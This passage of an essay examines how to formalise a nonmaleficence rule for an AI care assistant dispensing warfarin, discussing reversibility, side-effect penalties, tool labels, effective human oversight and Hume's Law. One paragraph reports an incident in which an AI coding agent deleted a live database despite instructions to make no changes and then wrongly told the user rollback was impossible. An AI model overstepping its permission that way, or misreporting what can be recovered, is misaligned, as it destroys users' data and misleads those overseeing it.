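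Doctors can restore the variable that warfarin changes, the blood's ability to clot. *Reversal and resumption of anticoagulants in patients with anticoagulant-associated intracerebral hemorrhage* (Yang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) reports that vitamin K injected into a vein takes up to a day to bring clotting back to normal. *Propensity score adjusted comparison of three-factor versus four-factor prothrombin complex concentrate* reports that the injection begins to work after one to two hours and that vitamin K by mouth takes longer. When a bleed in the brain grows, it mostly does so in the first few hours.

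In a trial that Yang and colleagues describe, a concentrate of clotting factors corrected clotting in 40 minutes on average, compared with more than 24 hours for plasma. But the concentrate can cause clots, which the warfarin was supposed to prevent.

Restoring the blood's ability to clot also doesn't undo a bleed. Yang and colleagues cite a registry in which the concentrate quickly corrected clotting in most patients with brain bleeds, but rates of death and disability remained high. *Reversal of Vitamin K Antagonist (VKA) effect in patients with severe bleeding*, a French study of patients treated with the concentrate, reports that 65.1% of those with bleeding inside the skull survived. Patients can therefore die even after doctors have reversed the drug, though these figures don't show how many more would have died without the concentrate.

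A usable predicate would therefore specify what has to be restored, who has to do it, how soon and at what cost.

| What has to be restored | By whom | Within an hour? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tablet to its box | The assistant, before the patient swallows it | Yes, if the slot works | None |
| Normal clotting | A hospital using only vitamin K | No | A return of the risk of clots |
| Normal clotting | A hospital using the concentrate | Often | A further risk of clots from the concentrate |
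| Brain tissue damaged by a bleed | A hospital using either drug | No, and not later either | Not applicable |

The hour has to include the time it takes somebody to notice the problem, which depends on oversight. Some software displays the deadline for reversing an action. In Fortanix's system for managing encryption keys, somebody can cancel the destruction of a "destroyed" key until a time shown in a table, after which the destruction is irreversible.

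Bioethicists have had a similar dispute about deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a current to the brain. Supporters call it reversible, unlike surgery that destroys brain tissue, because doctors can turn off the current. Critics reply that inserting the electrodes can itself damage tissue permanently. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, accepts this but argues that a procedure can be more or less reversible, depending on how many of its effects are reversible and how much those effects matter. For example, minor surgery and amputation both have irreversible effects, but a scar is much less serious than the loss of a limb.

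Pugh also separates effects that are merely temporary from those that somebody can control. A cold is temporary, but the patient can't decide when it ends. With deep brain stimulation, some effects stop when doctors turn off the current, and this control matters for the patient's autonomy. Pugh describes a man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulation helped him move but caused a mania that left him unable to make decisions. With the current off, he was competent again and chose to resume treatment, although this meant admission to a psychiatric ward.

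Warfarin's effect on clotting wears off after the patient stops taking it, and vitamin K gives doctors some control over it. Without vitamin K, a planning program treats the effect as reversible only if its model includes waiting as an action. In such a model, any effect that wears off is reversible, however long that takes.

Repeating an action may also change whether it is reversible. Pugh cites a study in which the benefits of brain stimulation persisted after doctors turned it off in patients who had received it for more than four and a half years. An earlier study found no such persistence after six months. The brain area may matter too. *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation* found lasting changes a month later in animals stimulated in one area, while in another area the changes seemed to come from the electrodes themselves. A rule that checks each action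 separately could classify every session as reversible and miss a permanent change that builds up over years.

### When nobody tries to undo the action

A rule-writer might avoid planning models and define reversibility by what happens when somebody tries to undo an action:

Reversible(a) ↔ (Restored(a) ← Tried(a))

The sign ↔ means "exactly when", Tried(a) means that somebody tries to undo *a*, and Restored(a) means that the earlier state returns. In ordinary logic, an implication is false only if its condition is true and its conclusion is false. If nobody tries to undo an action, the condition is false, so the implication is vacuously true and the action counts as reversible. The definition would therefore classify a patient's swallowing a tablet as reversible whenever nobody tried to reverse it.

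The philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed this problem in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), using the word "soluble". Suppose something is soluble exactly when it dissolves if put in water. A wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water would then be soluble. Carnap replaced such definitions with what he called reduction sentences, which apply the word only where somebody has carried out the test:

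(Reversible(a) ↔ Restored(a)) ← Tried(a)

| Did somebody try to undo it? | Did the earlier state return? | Faulty definition | Reduction sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reversible | Reversible |
| Yes | No | Not reversible | Not reversible |
| No | No | Reversible | Undetermined |

The reduction sentence removes the false verdict in the last row but gives no other verdict. This is a serious limitation for a program that checks actions beforehand. At eight o'clock, nobody can have tried to undo a dose that the assistant hasn't given yet, so the reduction sentence never determines the input when the draft rule needs it.

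Carnap allowed people to add reduction sentences for other tests. For a database, one could add that if somebody has rehearsed the deletion on a copy, the deletion is reversible exactly when the rehearsal restored the data. This gives an answer in advance. But the two sentences together imply that rehearsals and real attempts always agree, a factual claim that may be false. If a rehearsal succeeds on a small copy and the real recovery fails, the sentences give contradictory answers, and somebody has to give one up.

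The planning definition avoids the original problem because a suitable sequence of actions only has to exist in the model, not be carried out, so its results depend on the model's accuracy. The definition can still give vacuous results when applied to a set of states. In the dispenser model, the assistant can never return a tablet while the slot is jammed, so returning a tablet counts as reversible in every state with a jammed slot. By the definitions of Chrpa and colleagues, it also counts as irreversible in all those states. A program should therefore check that the action is possible in at least one of the states before reporting either result.

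### Leaving things as they were

Restoring the whole state is often more than anyone wants, since a tablet that does its job changes the patient's blood. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, instead let people list the conditions that an agent has to preserve. They define two constraints on a plan:

- dont-disturb(C): if *C* is true at the start, it stays true after every action.
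- restore(C): if *C* is true at the start, it is true again at the end of the plan, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the agent's goals, which take priority over the restore constraint. In their example, a software agent has to free disk space, and the dont-disturb constraint requires every file to either exist or have a copy on tape. To delete a paper that has no copy, the agent has to copy it to tape first. Otherwise it has to find another way to free the space, and if no safe way exists, it refuses the task. The restore constraint covers tidying up, such as compressing a file again after printing it.

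In the deletion example, the agent makes the action recoverable before it acts, which is more useful than just asking whether the action is reversible. But the condition requires only that a copy exist, so it can be met even if no one can read the tape the copy is stored on.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledge a weakness in the restore procedure. The planner finds a way to reach its goal before it looks for ways to clean up. If it can't clean up, it drops that requirement, even if another way to reach the goal would have left no mess. They report that this didn't happen in the cases they investigated, because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible. They also assume that the agent has complete information, that nothing else changes the world and that every effect is predictable, none of which is true for a patient on warfarin.

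Later researchers tried to do without a list of conditions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), discussed penalising an agent for its impact on its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, based such a penalty on the states that an agent can no longer reach:

penalty = average over all states *x* of max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

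Here R(s, x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from its current state *s* to *x*, and *b* is a baseline state. If there are ten states, and the agent could have reached all of them from the baseline but can now reach only eight, the penalty is 0.2. An action that makes more states unreachable gets a larger penalty, whereas a yes-or-no test treats all irreversible actions alike.

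The choice of baseline causes problems here, as it did for harm. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from doing anything irreversible. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, this led the agent to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, it can earn a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, then put the vase back so that it breaks as it would have anyway. The researchers therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

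Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalised an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals, even if that ability increased. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the method in a larger game world in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. These experiments were simulations, where a program can calculate or learn what remains reachable. Applying the method to a patient at home would first require a reliable model of what her body can recover from.

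### Labels and backups

Agents that use other people's software often rely on labels instead of models. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools, added such labels to its specification in March 2025. Developers can mark a tool as read-only, meaning that it changes nothing. If a tool does make changes, they can mark it as destructive or as making only additions. If the labels are missing, the cautious default is to assume that the tool may make destructive changes.

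Under the specification, these labels are hints and may be inaccurate. An application must treat a tool's labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is sensible because whoever supplies a tool also supplies its labels, and a malicious or careless supplier could mark a deletion tool as read-only.

Even if a developer labels a tool honestly, the label doesn't determine whether Reversible(a) is true. A tool that sends an email only adds something, but the sender may have no way to get the message back. A tool that deletes a file is destructive, but the deletion is reversible if a good backup exists. The developer of a dispensing tool could reasonably say that it only adds a log entry and releases a tablet, but the tablet can't be returned once the patient has swallowed it. The label also describes the tool in general rather than each use of it, so it stays the same when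 the return slot jams and a tablet can't be put back.

One could instead assess whether the agent recognises irreversible actions. Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, propose a scoring scheme for AI agents that includes "irreversibility awareness" under harm avoidance. In some of their suggested tests, an agent should ask for confirmation before deleting a file or sending an email. They have not yet reported results.

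An agent can also be wrong about reversibility after it has acted. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent, reported that it had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent then told him that it was impossible to roll the database back to an earlier saved version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

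The agent called a reversible deletion irreversible. A program that took Reversible(a) from the agent's statements would have blocked the deletion, but only by accident, and an agent that mistakes the state of a backup could just as easily call an irreversible action reversible. The mistake was also dangerous because a user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still recoverable. A log entry from a recent test in which somebody restored the database would be better evidence than the agent's statement, if it also records how long the backup will remain available.

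## What does it take for an action to be overseen?

Overseen(a), the draft rule's third condition, is harder to check than it looks, because a record of approval doesn't show whether the approver had the information she needed. Suppose a nurse has to approve each dose of warfarin on a screen before the dispenser opens. The screen shows the patient's name, the dose, her last blood test and a list of her medicines. The nurse presses "approve", and the log records her name and the time. Any two auditors would agree that somebody approved the dose. But the list leaves out an interacting antibiotic that another clinic prescribed the day before, and the nurse would have stopped the dose if she had known about it.

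Overseen(a) could mean that a person recorded an approval, or that a person could have caught a mistake and prevented the harm. The duty not to harm requires someone who can catch mistakes, but the log shows only that an approval was recorded. Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, propose that a practitioner, patient or proxy should be able to question and reject an AI agent's decisions, and that the record should identify this person for legal accountability. Recording a name helps with accountability, but it doesn't show that the person knew enough to reject a bad decision.

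### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. On their definition, a person oversees a system effectively exactly when she has all of the following:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
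- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce risks, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

Each condition excludes a familiar kind of bad oversight. Someone with a broken stop button lacks causal power, and so does someone whose objections the organisation routinely ignores. Sterz and colleagues call the choices these people have "pseudo-options". A person who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack self-control, as Sterz and colleagues use the term, because the work is so dull that her mind wanders. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software may have power, knowledge and self-control, and use them to reject applicants of color.

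A log can supply some evidence about each condition.

| Condition | What a log could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The screen offered a "stop" button, which worked in last week's test | Whether the clinic would have acted on her objection tonight |
| Epistemic access | What the screen displayed, for how long, and what training she had | Whether she understood it, or what was missing from it |
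| Self-control | The length of her shift and the number of approvals that hour | Whether she was paying attention |
| Fitting intentions | Her other duties, and a pattern in her past decisions | What she was trying to do this time |

The nurse may do well on every item in the middle column. She has a working button, a short shift and no reason to wish the patient ill, and she may have read the whole screen carefully. She still lacks epistemic access, because she doesn't know about the antibiotic. The software never had that information, so the antibiotic is missing from both the screen and the log. An auditor would have to compare the log with the other clinic's files to find the omission.

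Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By that standard, the nurse isn't responsible for failing to prevent the bleed, although hers is the only name in the log. A related study, *Don't blame me* (2026), found that participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results concern feelings of responsibility and don't show which group would have prevented more crashes.

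Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. But Overseen(a) is either true or false, so somebody has to choose a threshold for each setting. For example, a nurse needs to know less to check a vitamin tablet than to check warfarin.

### Control by people other than the nurse

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, approach the same problem from the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because someone can be present and able to press a button but lack the information or options that matter. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

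Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that someone knows a thing only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. For the evening dose, two statements would have to be true:

- If the patient were taking nothing that interacts with warfarin, the dose would go ahead.
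- If she were taking something that does, the dose would not go ahead.

An ordinary implication is vacuously true when its condition is false, but neither of these statements is. The nurse and her screen satisfy the first statement and fail the second, because she would have approved the dose either way. On the many evenings with no new antibiotic, nobody could tell this from the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier with the same fault. It distinguished wolves from huskies in its test photographs only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

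Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, because no one has both kinds of understanding. The same could happen with the dispenser. Its engineers may know that the medicine list comes from one clinic and expect the nurse to check for medicines from elsewhere, while the nurse accepts that checking is her job but believes the list is complete.

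A clinic could record that it told the nurse where the list comes from, and test whether she remembers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot has to check beforehand whether the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do, and that designers have to make such a check possible. A line on the nurse's screen naming the clinics whose records it covers would let her make that kind of check. A better remedy would be to change the surroundings, as they suggest doing with separate lanes where self-driving cars can't cope with cyclists. If every pharmacy had to notify the dispenser's operator of a new prescription, the nurse wouldn't have to discover the antibiotic by herself.

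Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is to blame for that reason. A nurse who approved a dangerous dose out of malice would also be in control. A rule about nonmaleficence therefore needs something like the fourth condition of Sterz and colleagues, that the overseer has fitting intentions, even though this condition is the hardest to log.

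### Consent as an older parallel

Medicine has long had a similar problem with informed consent. A signature on a form is easy to observe, but it doesn't make consent valid. The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A signed form is fair evidence that somebody offered the information, but weak evidence that the patient understood it and even weaker evidence that she felt free to refuse.

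These elements correspond roughly to the conditions for oversight. Comprehension is a form of epistemic access, and a patient who doesn't feel able to refuse has only a pseudo-option. The Belmont Report makes researchers responsible for checking whether participants have understood, and suggests that an oral or written test may sometimes be suitable. A test lets another person observe part of what someone understands. A clinic could similarly test a nurse by asking her, before she approves a dose, which medicines the patient takes.

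However, the nurse could pass the test by naming every medicine on the screen and still not know about the antibiotic. The clinic testing her may not know about it either, unlike a doctor testing a patient's understanding, who usually knows the right answers. It would be more useful to ask how she would find out about a medicine that isn't on the list.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

The evidence on medical reviewers is mostly discouraging. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited,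 and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to address the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The sample is small and no real patient was waiting for a reply, but the task was close to the nurse's, since both involve approving a program's work.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

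| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The product was simulated, and one wrong suggestion in three or four is a high rate, so the percentages may not hold in a clinic. But rarer errors could be harder to catch. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational for people to attend to other things.

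The radiologists at least had the decisive evidence in front of them. The nurse would have to notice that something was missing, which *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, identifies as particularly difficult. She would also have to call another clinic to confirm her suspicion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a program when its output is harder to verify.

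Review can also work well. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One plausible reason is that reviewers can compare the note with what somebody said.

Edit logs don't show how carefully people review. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes (14.9%) unchanged. Some physicians changed under 2% of the words on average, and one changed more than 69%. A physician may have read an unchanged note closely and found it correct, or may not have read it at all. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which notes contained errors, as Biro and colleagues did because they had planted them.

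### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that oversight requirements can do harm even when everybody follows them. He compared what 41 policy documents expect of human reviewers with research on how people use algorithms, and concludes that the vast majority of the evidence shows people can't reliably do what the policies require. People follow bad advice and override good advice. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm's output may also make people trust it more, even when it is wrong.

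If oversight doesn't work, a policy that requires it gives false reassurance. Officials can justify adopting an algorithm they would otherwise have to reject by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the agency's leaders or the vendor, despite having had little power over the design. Green's example is a Wisconsin court case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may only confirm what a judge would have decided without it. A score can improve sentences only by influencing them, and then the judge's discretion no longer protects against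 the score's errors.

The nurse's approval could have the same effect. A clinic might accept a dispenser that uses only one set of records because a nurse checks every dose, even though she sees the same records. When an algorithm leaves out something essential, Green recommends adding it or no longer using the algorithm. He would also require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

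Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but warn against rejecting human oversight altogether. They cite cases in which people did catch a machine's errors, and list changes that might help more people catch them. Training can expose reviewers to the system's mistakes. A reviewer can form her own view before she sees the program's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor her judgement. Some record-keeping can backfire, since a nurse who has to file a report whenever she overrides the program may decide that an override isn't worth the trouble. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, adds that designers may not be able to prevent bad intentions but can make the work more motivating.

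Sterz and colleagues describe another method, in which the program proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the program proceeds, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people choose more accurately from such a set than from all the possible answers. The method would do little for the patient on warfarin, because the program would calculate the set from the same incomplete record.

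The two positions are closer than they look. Green would let agencies rely on human review once they have shown that it works, and better-designed review could pass that test. He rejects the inference from "a person approved it" to "it is safe", and the draft rule relies on a similar inference if a log entry is enough to satisfy Overseen(a).

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the 2024 text that Sterz and colleagues quote, the people who oversee a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

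- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 26 also requires the organisations using such a system to give these people the necessary competence, training, authority and support. So the Act requires much more than a recorded approval. Its list covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well and self-control in part, but includes little about intentions. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list mentions the system's output but never its input. The nurse can interpret "5 mg, approved range" correctly and still not know that the program had no record of the antibiotic. Arguably, this is one of the "limitations" she has to understand, but the wording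 is vague enough that courts may have to decide.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The later date would probably apply to a dispenser if it counts as a high-risk medical device.

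### Noticing in time

The draft rule lists Reversible(a) and Overseen(a) as separate conditions, but in practice each depends on the other. Even if there is a way back to the earlier state, somebody has to take it, and nobody will do so before noticing that something is wrong. If *n* is the time until someone notices the error, *r* the time they need to act on it, and *w* the time during which the remedy still works, an action is reversible in practice only if:

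n + r ≤ w

For the evening dose, *w* depends on what has to be undone.

| When somebody learns of the antibiotic | What they can still do |
|---|---|
| Before the dispenser opens | Hold the dose |
| While the tablet is on the tray | Return it, if the slot works |
| The next morning | Ask a doctor to check the patient's blood and counter the drug if necessary |
| After a bleed in the brain | Restore clotting, but not the damaged tissue |

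A nurse who watches the tray all evening without knowing about the antibiotic never notices the error, so *n* has no limit and the working return slot is of no use. Noticing the error, in turn, helps only while the nurse has causal power over the tablet. Once the patient swallows it, her stop button can't affect that dose.

Checking the two conditions separately can therefore mislead. Suppose the dispenser releases a tablet at eight in the evening and the patient swallows it a minute later. The clinic counts the dose as reversible because the tablet can go back into its box until it is swallowed, and as overseen because a nurse reviews the dispenser's log every morning at nine. Both inputs are true, so the rule clears the dose, but nobody is watching during the minute when a mistake is easy to undo.

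Bisson and colleagues connect the two conditions differently, by requiring human intervention when an outcome is high-risk or irreversible. This directs the reviewer's attention to cases that can't be corrected later. But swallowing a tablet is always irreversible, so the nurse would have to approve a dose every evening. Nearly every dose would be correct, and such routine work encourages automation bias.

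A rule-writer could instead replace both conditions with a single predicate that is true only if somebody would notice an error in time to undo it. The clinic can't determine this from a log either, but it can test it with a drill. It could add an interacting antibiotic to a fictitious patient's record at another clinic, leave the nurses to their usual work, and measure how long it takes one of them to stop the dose.

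## Can facts entail an ethical verdict?

Suppose the clinic's medicine lists are complete, a drill has shown that a nurse would notice a mistake in time, and all three inputs to the draft rule are true of tonight's dose. The program concludes that giving the warfarin is nonmaleficent, which it can do only because the draft rule is itself a premise, in line 5 of the derivation. The rule needs no defense if it is a truth of logic or follows from the meanings of its words, but if it is a moral claim, someone has to defend it, and better records won't help with that.

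### Getting "ought" from "is"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume observed that writers on morality start with statements about God or human affairs, which use "is", and then switch without explanation to statements that use "ought". He thought they should explain this switch, because he couldn't see how anyone could deduce an "ought" from premises that lacked one. Philosophers now use the name Hume's Law for the claim that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, such as one about what someone ought to do.

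The logician Arthur Prior defended this law in 1949 and attacked it in 1960. Charles Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*, presents the attack as two short arguments.

| | First argument | Second argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Tea-drinking is common in England. | Tea-drinking is not common in England. Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. |
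| Conclusion | Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. | All New Zealanders ought to be shot. |

Both arguments are valid. The "or" sentence appears in each, and it is either normative or not. If it is, the first argument goes from a plain fact to a normative conclusion. If it isn't, the second argument does. Either way, Hume's Law seems to be false.

Nobody could use these arguments to find out what to do, and Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, explains why. The fact about tea entails equally well that tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. So the "ought" in the first conclusion does no work. Pigden calls an expression vacuous in a conclusion if one can replace it throughout that conclusion with any expression of the same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. He then proves the following for standard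 logic:

A predicate can't occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it also occurs in the premises.

The proof relies on reinterpreting a predicate that occurs in the conclusion but not in the premises. However we reinterpret it, true premises stay true. If some reinterpretation made the conclusion false, the argument would have true premises and a false conclusion, so it wouldn't be valid. In Prior's second argument, the truth of the conclusion depends on what "ought" means, but "ought" also occurs in a premise.

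The theorem applies to the evening dose. Without line 5, the premises are ¬Harms(d), Reversible(d) and Overseen(d), and none of them contains "nonmaleficent". If we read that word as "peppermint-flavoured", the premises would still be true but the conclusion would be false. The draft rule is therefore not a truth of logic, but neither is the rule that people who take warfarin have a raised risk of bleeding, which needs a medical premise. Pigden concludes that the gap is no reason to think moral claims less factual than others, since there is a similar gap between premises that don't mention hedgehogs and conclusions about them.

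Pigden's proof treats "ought" as an ordinary word, but many logicians give it logical laws of its own, as they do "not" and "and". One proposed law is that "ought" implies "can". If that is a law of logic, the fact that a care robot can't climb stairs entails that the robot has no obligation to climb them. George Mavrodes raised this problem for Hume's Law in 1964. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, likewise argues that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", so Hume's Law is false as it stands. Pigden replies that such principles aren't laws of logic, because people have held moral views that break them without contradicting themselves, even if those views were wrong. Martin Luther, for example, thought that God's foreknowledge makes every human act necessary, and also that God forbids some of those acts.

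Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, accepts the inference from "can't" and limits the law instead. Her models contain a set of possible worlds, some of which count as ideal, and a thing ought to be so if it is so in every ideal world. A sentence is normative if one can turn it from true to false just by changing which worlds are ideal. Her theorem, in words, is:

Descriptive premises don't entail a normative conclusion, unless their truth guarantees that the conclusion stays true whichever worlds count as ideal.

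Prior's first argument falls under the exception because, if tea-drinking is common in England, the "or" sentence is true whatever the ideals are. In his second argument, the premises taken together are normative, so the theorem doesn't apply. The robot example also falls under the exception, because a robot that can't climb the stairs in any possible world can't climb them in an ideal one.

The exception covers every valid argument from descriptive premises, because changing the ideals never makes those premises false and so can't make the conclusion false either. The theorem therefore can't rule out a particular inference by itself. It does suggest a useful test, which is to hold all the facts fixed and ask whether different ideals would change the verdict. They would change the draft rule's verdict if "nonmaleficent" is meant to imply anything about how the assistant ought to behave. If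 the patient's daughter and the nurse both accepted all three inputs, they would still disagree because their ideals differ.

### Could the rule be true by definition?

A rule-writer might reply that "nonmaleficent" means "harmless, reversible and overseen". The rule would then need no defence, but Pigden points out that a word defined by stipulation has no more content than the words it replaces. The program would derive only a shorter name for the three facts it was given, which would leave open whether the assistant should give the tablet.

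Alternatively, the rule might report what people already mean by the word. G. E. Moore proposed a test for such claims in *Principia Ethica* (1903), now called the open question argument. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, phrases the question as "I see that this act is A, but is it good?" People can wonder whether a pleasant act is good, whereas nobody who understands English can seriously wonder whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. Moore thought the question stays open whatever description replaces A, and concluded that goodness is a simple property outside the natural world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* treats his view as the model example of non-naturalism but calls it unclear in crucial respects. Similarly, one can grant that patients with the same record do no worse with the tablet than without it, and still ask whether giving it to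 this patient is harmless.

Moore's critics reply that an identity can be true without being obvious. Before modern chemistry, people who knew what "water" meant could still have treated it as an open question whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Even a truth of meaning can be hard to see. For example, it can take a long proof to show that two mathematical expressions are equivalent.

PhilPapers' *The naturalistic fallacy* helps here by separating three claims that people have attacked under that name:

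- One can define moral concepts in non-moral terms.
- Moral properties are identical with non-moral properties.
- Moral conclusions follow from wholly non-moral premises.

The open question argument bears mainly on the first claim, and the example of water counters it only when it is used against the second. Pigden, for instance, thinks Moore was right that no natural word means the same as "good", but allows that goodness may still be a natural property. According to McPherson, the most influential defences of Moore now rely on the role of ethical concepts in deliberation. Judging that a tablet would harm someone seems to bear directly on whether to give it, and it is hard to explain how a purely natural description could do that.

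The reply to Moore helps the rule-writer less than it seems to. Even if harm is identical with a fall in some measurable quantity, the program needs that identity as a premise, and someone has to discover it. Chemists could discover what water is by splitting it and weighing the parts, but there is no agreed experiment for harm. People who have tried to define harm disagree, for example, about whether Batman harms Robin by keeping golf clubs he had meant to give him.

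### Words that describe and judge at once

Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, challenges this separation of facts from verdicts with the example of rudeness. Behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone who admits that a remark did this can't then deny that it was rude, even though calling it rude is a criticism. Pigden, who disagrees with her, reports her more general claim that a man can't decide for himself what is evidence of wrongness, any more than he can decide what is evidence of a brain tumour.

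Bernard Williams later called concepts of this kind "thick", in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "ought". Cruelty, courage and treachery are standard examples, because each seems to both describe and evaluate an act. "Harm" often works this way too. Hutler and colleagues wrote that a surgeon's incision isn't a harm but a nicked artery is. Both are cuts, and the difference is partly that the second shouldn't have happened.

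This leaves two ways of reading Harms(a) in a rule.

| Reading of Harms(a) | Can records or tests settle the input? | What kind of claim is "what harms is maleficent"? |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive, such as "causes a bleed that needs a transfusion" | Often | A moral premise |
| Thick, as in everyday speech | Only with somebody's judgement | Something close to a truth of meaning |

Both readings require a moral judgement, but they differ in who makes it. Under the first, the person who writes the rule makes it, so the rule is open to dispute and the input hardly is. Under the second, the person who enters the value makes it, so the input is open to dispute instead.

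Perhaps one could split a thick concept into a description and an attitude, and give the program only the description. John McDowell doubted that this always works in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He argued that an outsider who didn't grasp the concern behind such a word couldn't predict how its users would apply it to new cases, because the things it covers need not form a kind recognisable in purely descriptive terms. For example, harms to a patient could include a broken hip, an emptied bank account, a false rumour and the removal of a robot pet she loves. The physical facts of these cases give little idea of what else counts as harm, but somebody who cares about the patient can see at once that throwing out her photograph album does and throwing out her junk mail doesn't.

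Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered this line of thought in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn a moral word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, often in agreement with one another. This ability would be a mystery if the examples had nothing descriptive in common, so a competent user must be following some pattern, whether or not she can say what it is. A defender of McDowell can reply that the pattern is that the cases are all harms, which only someone with the concept of harm can see.

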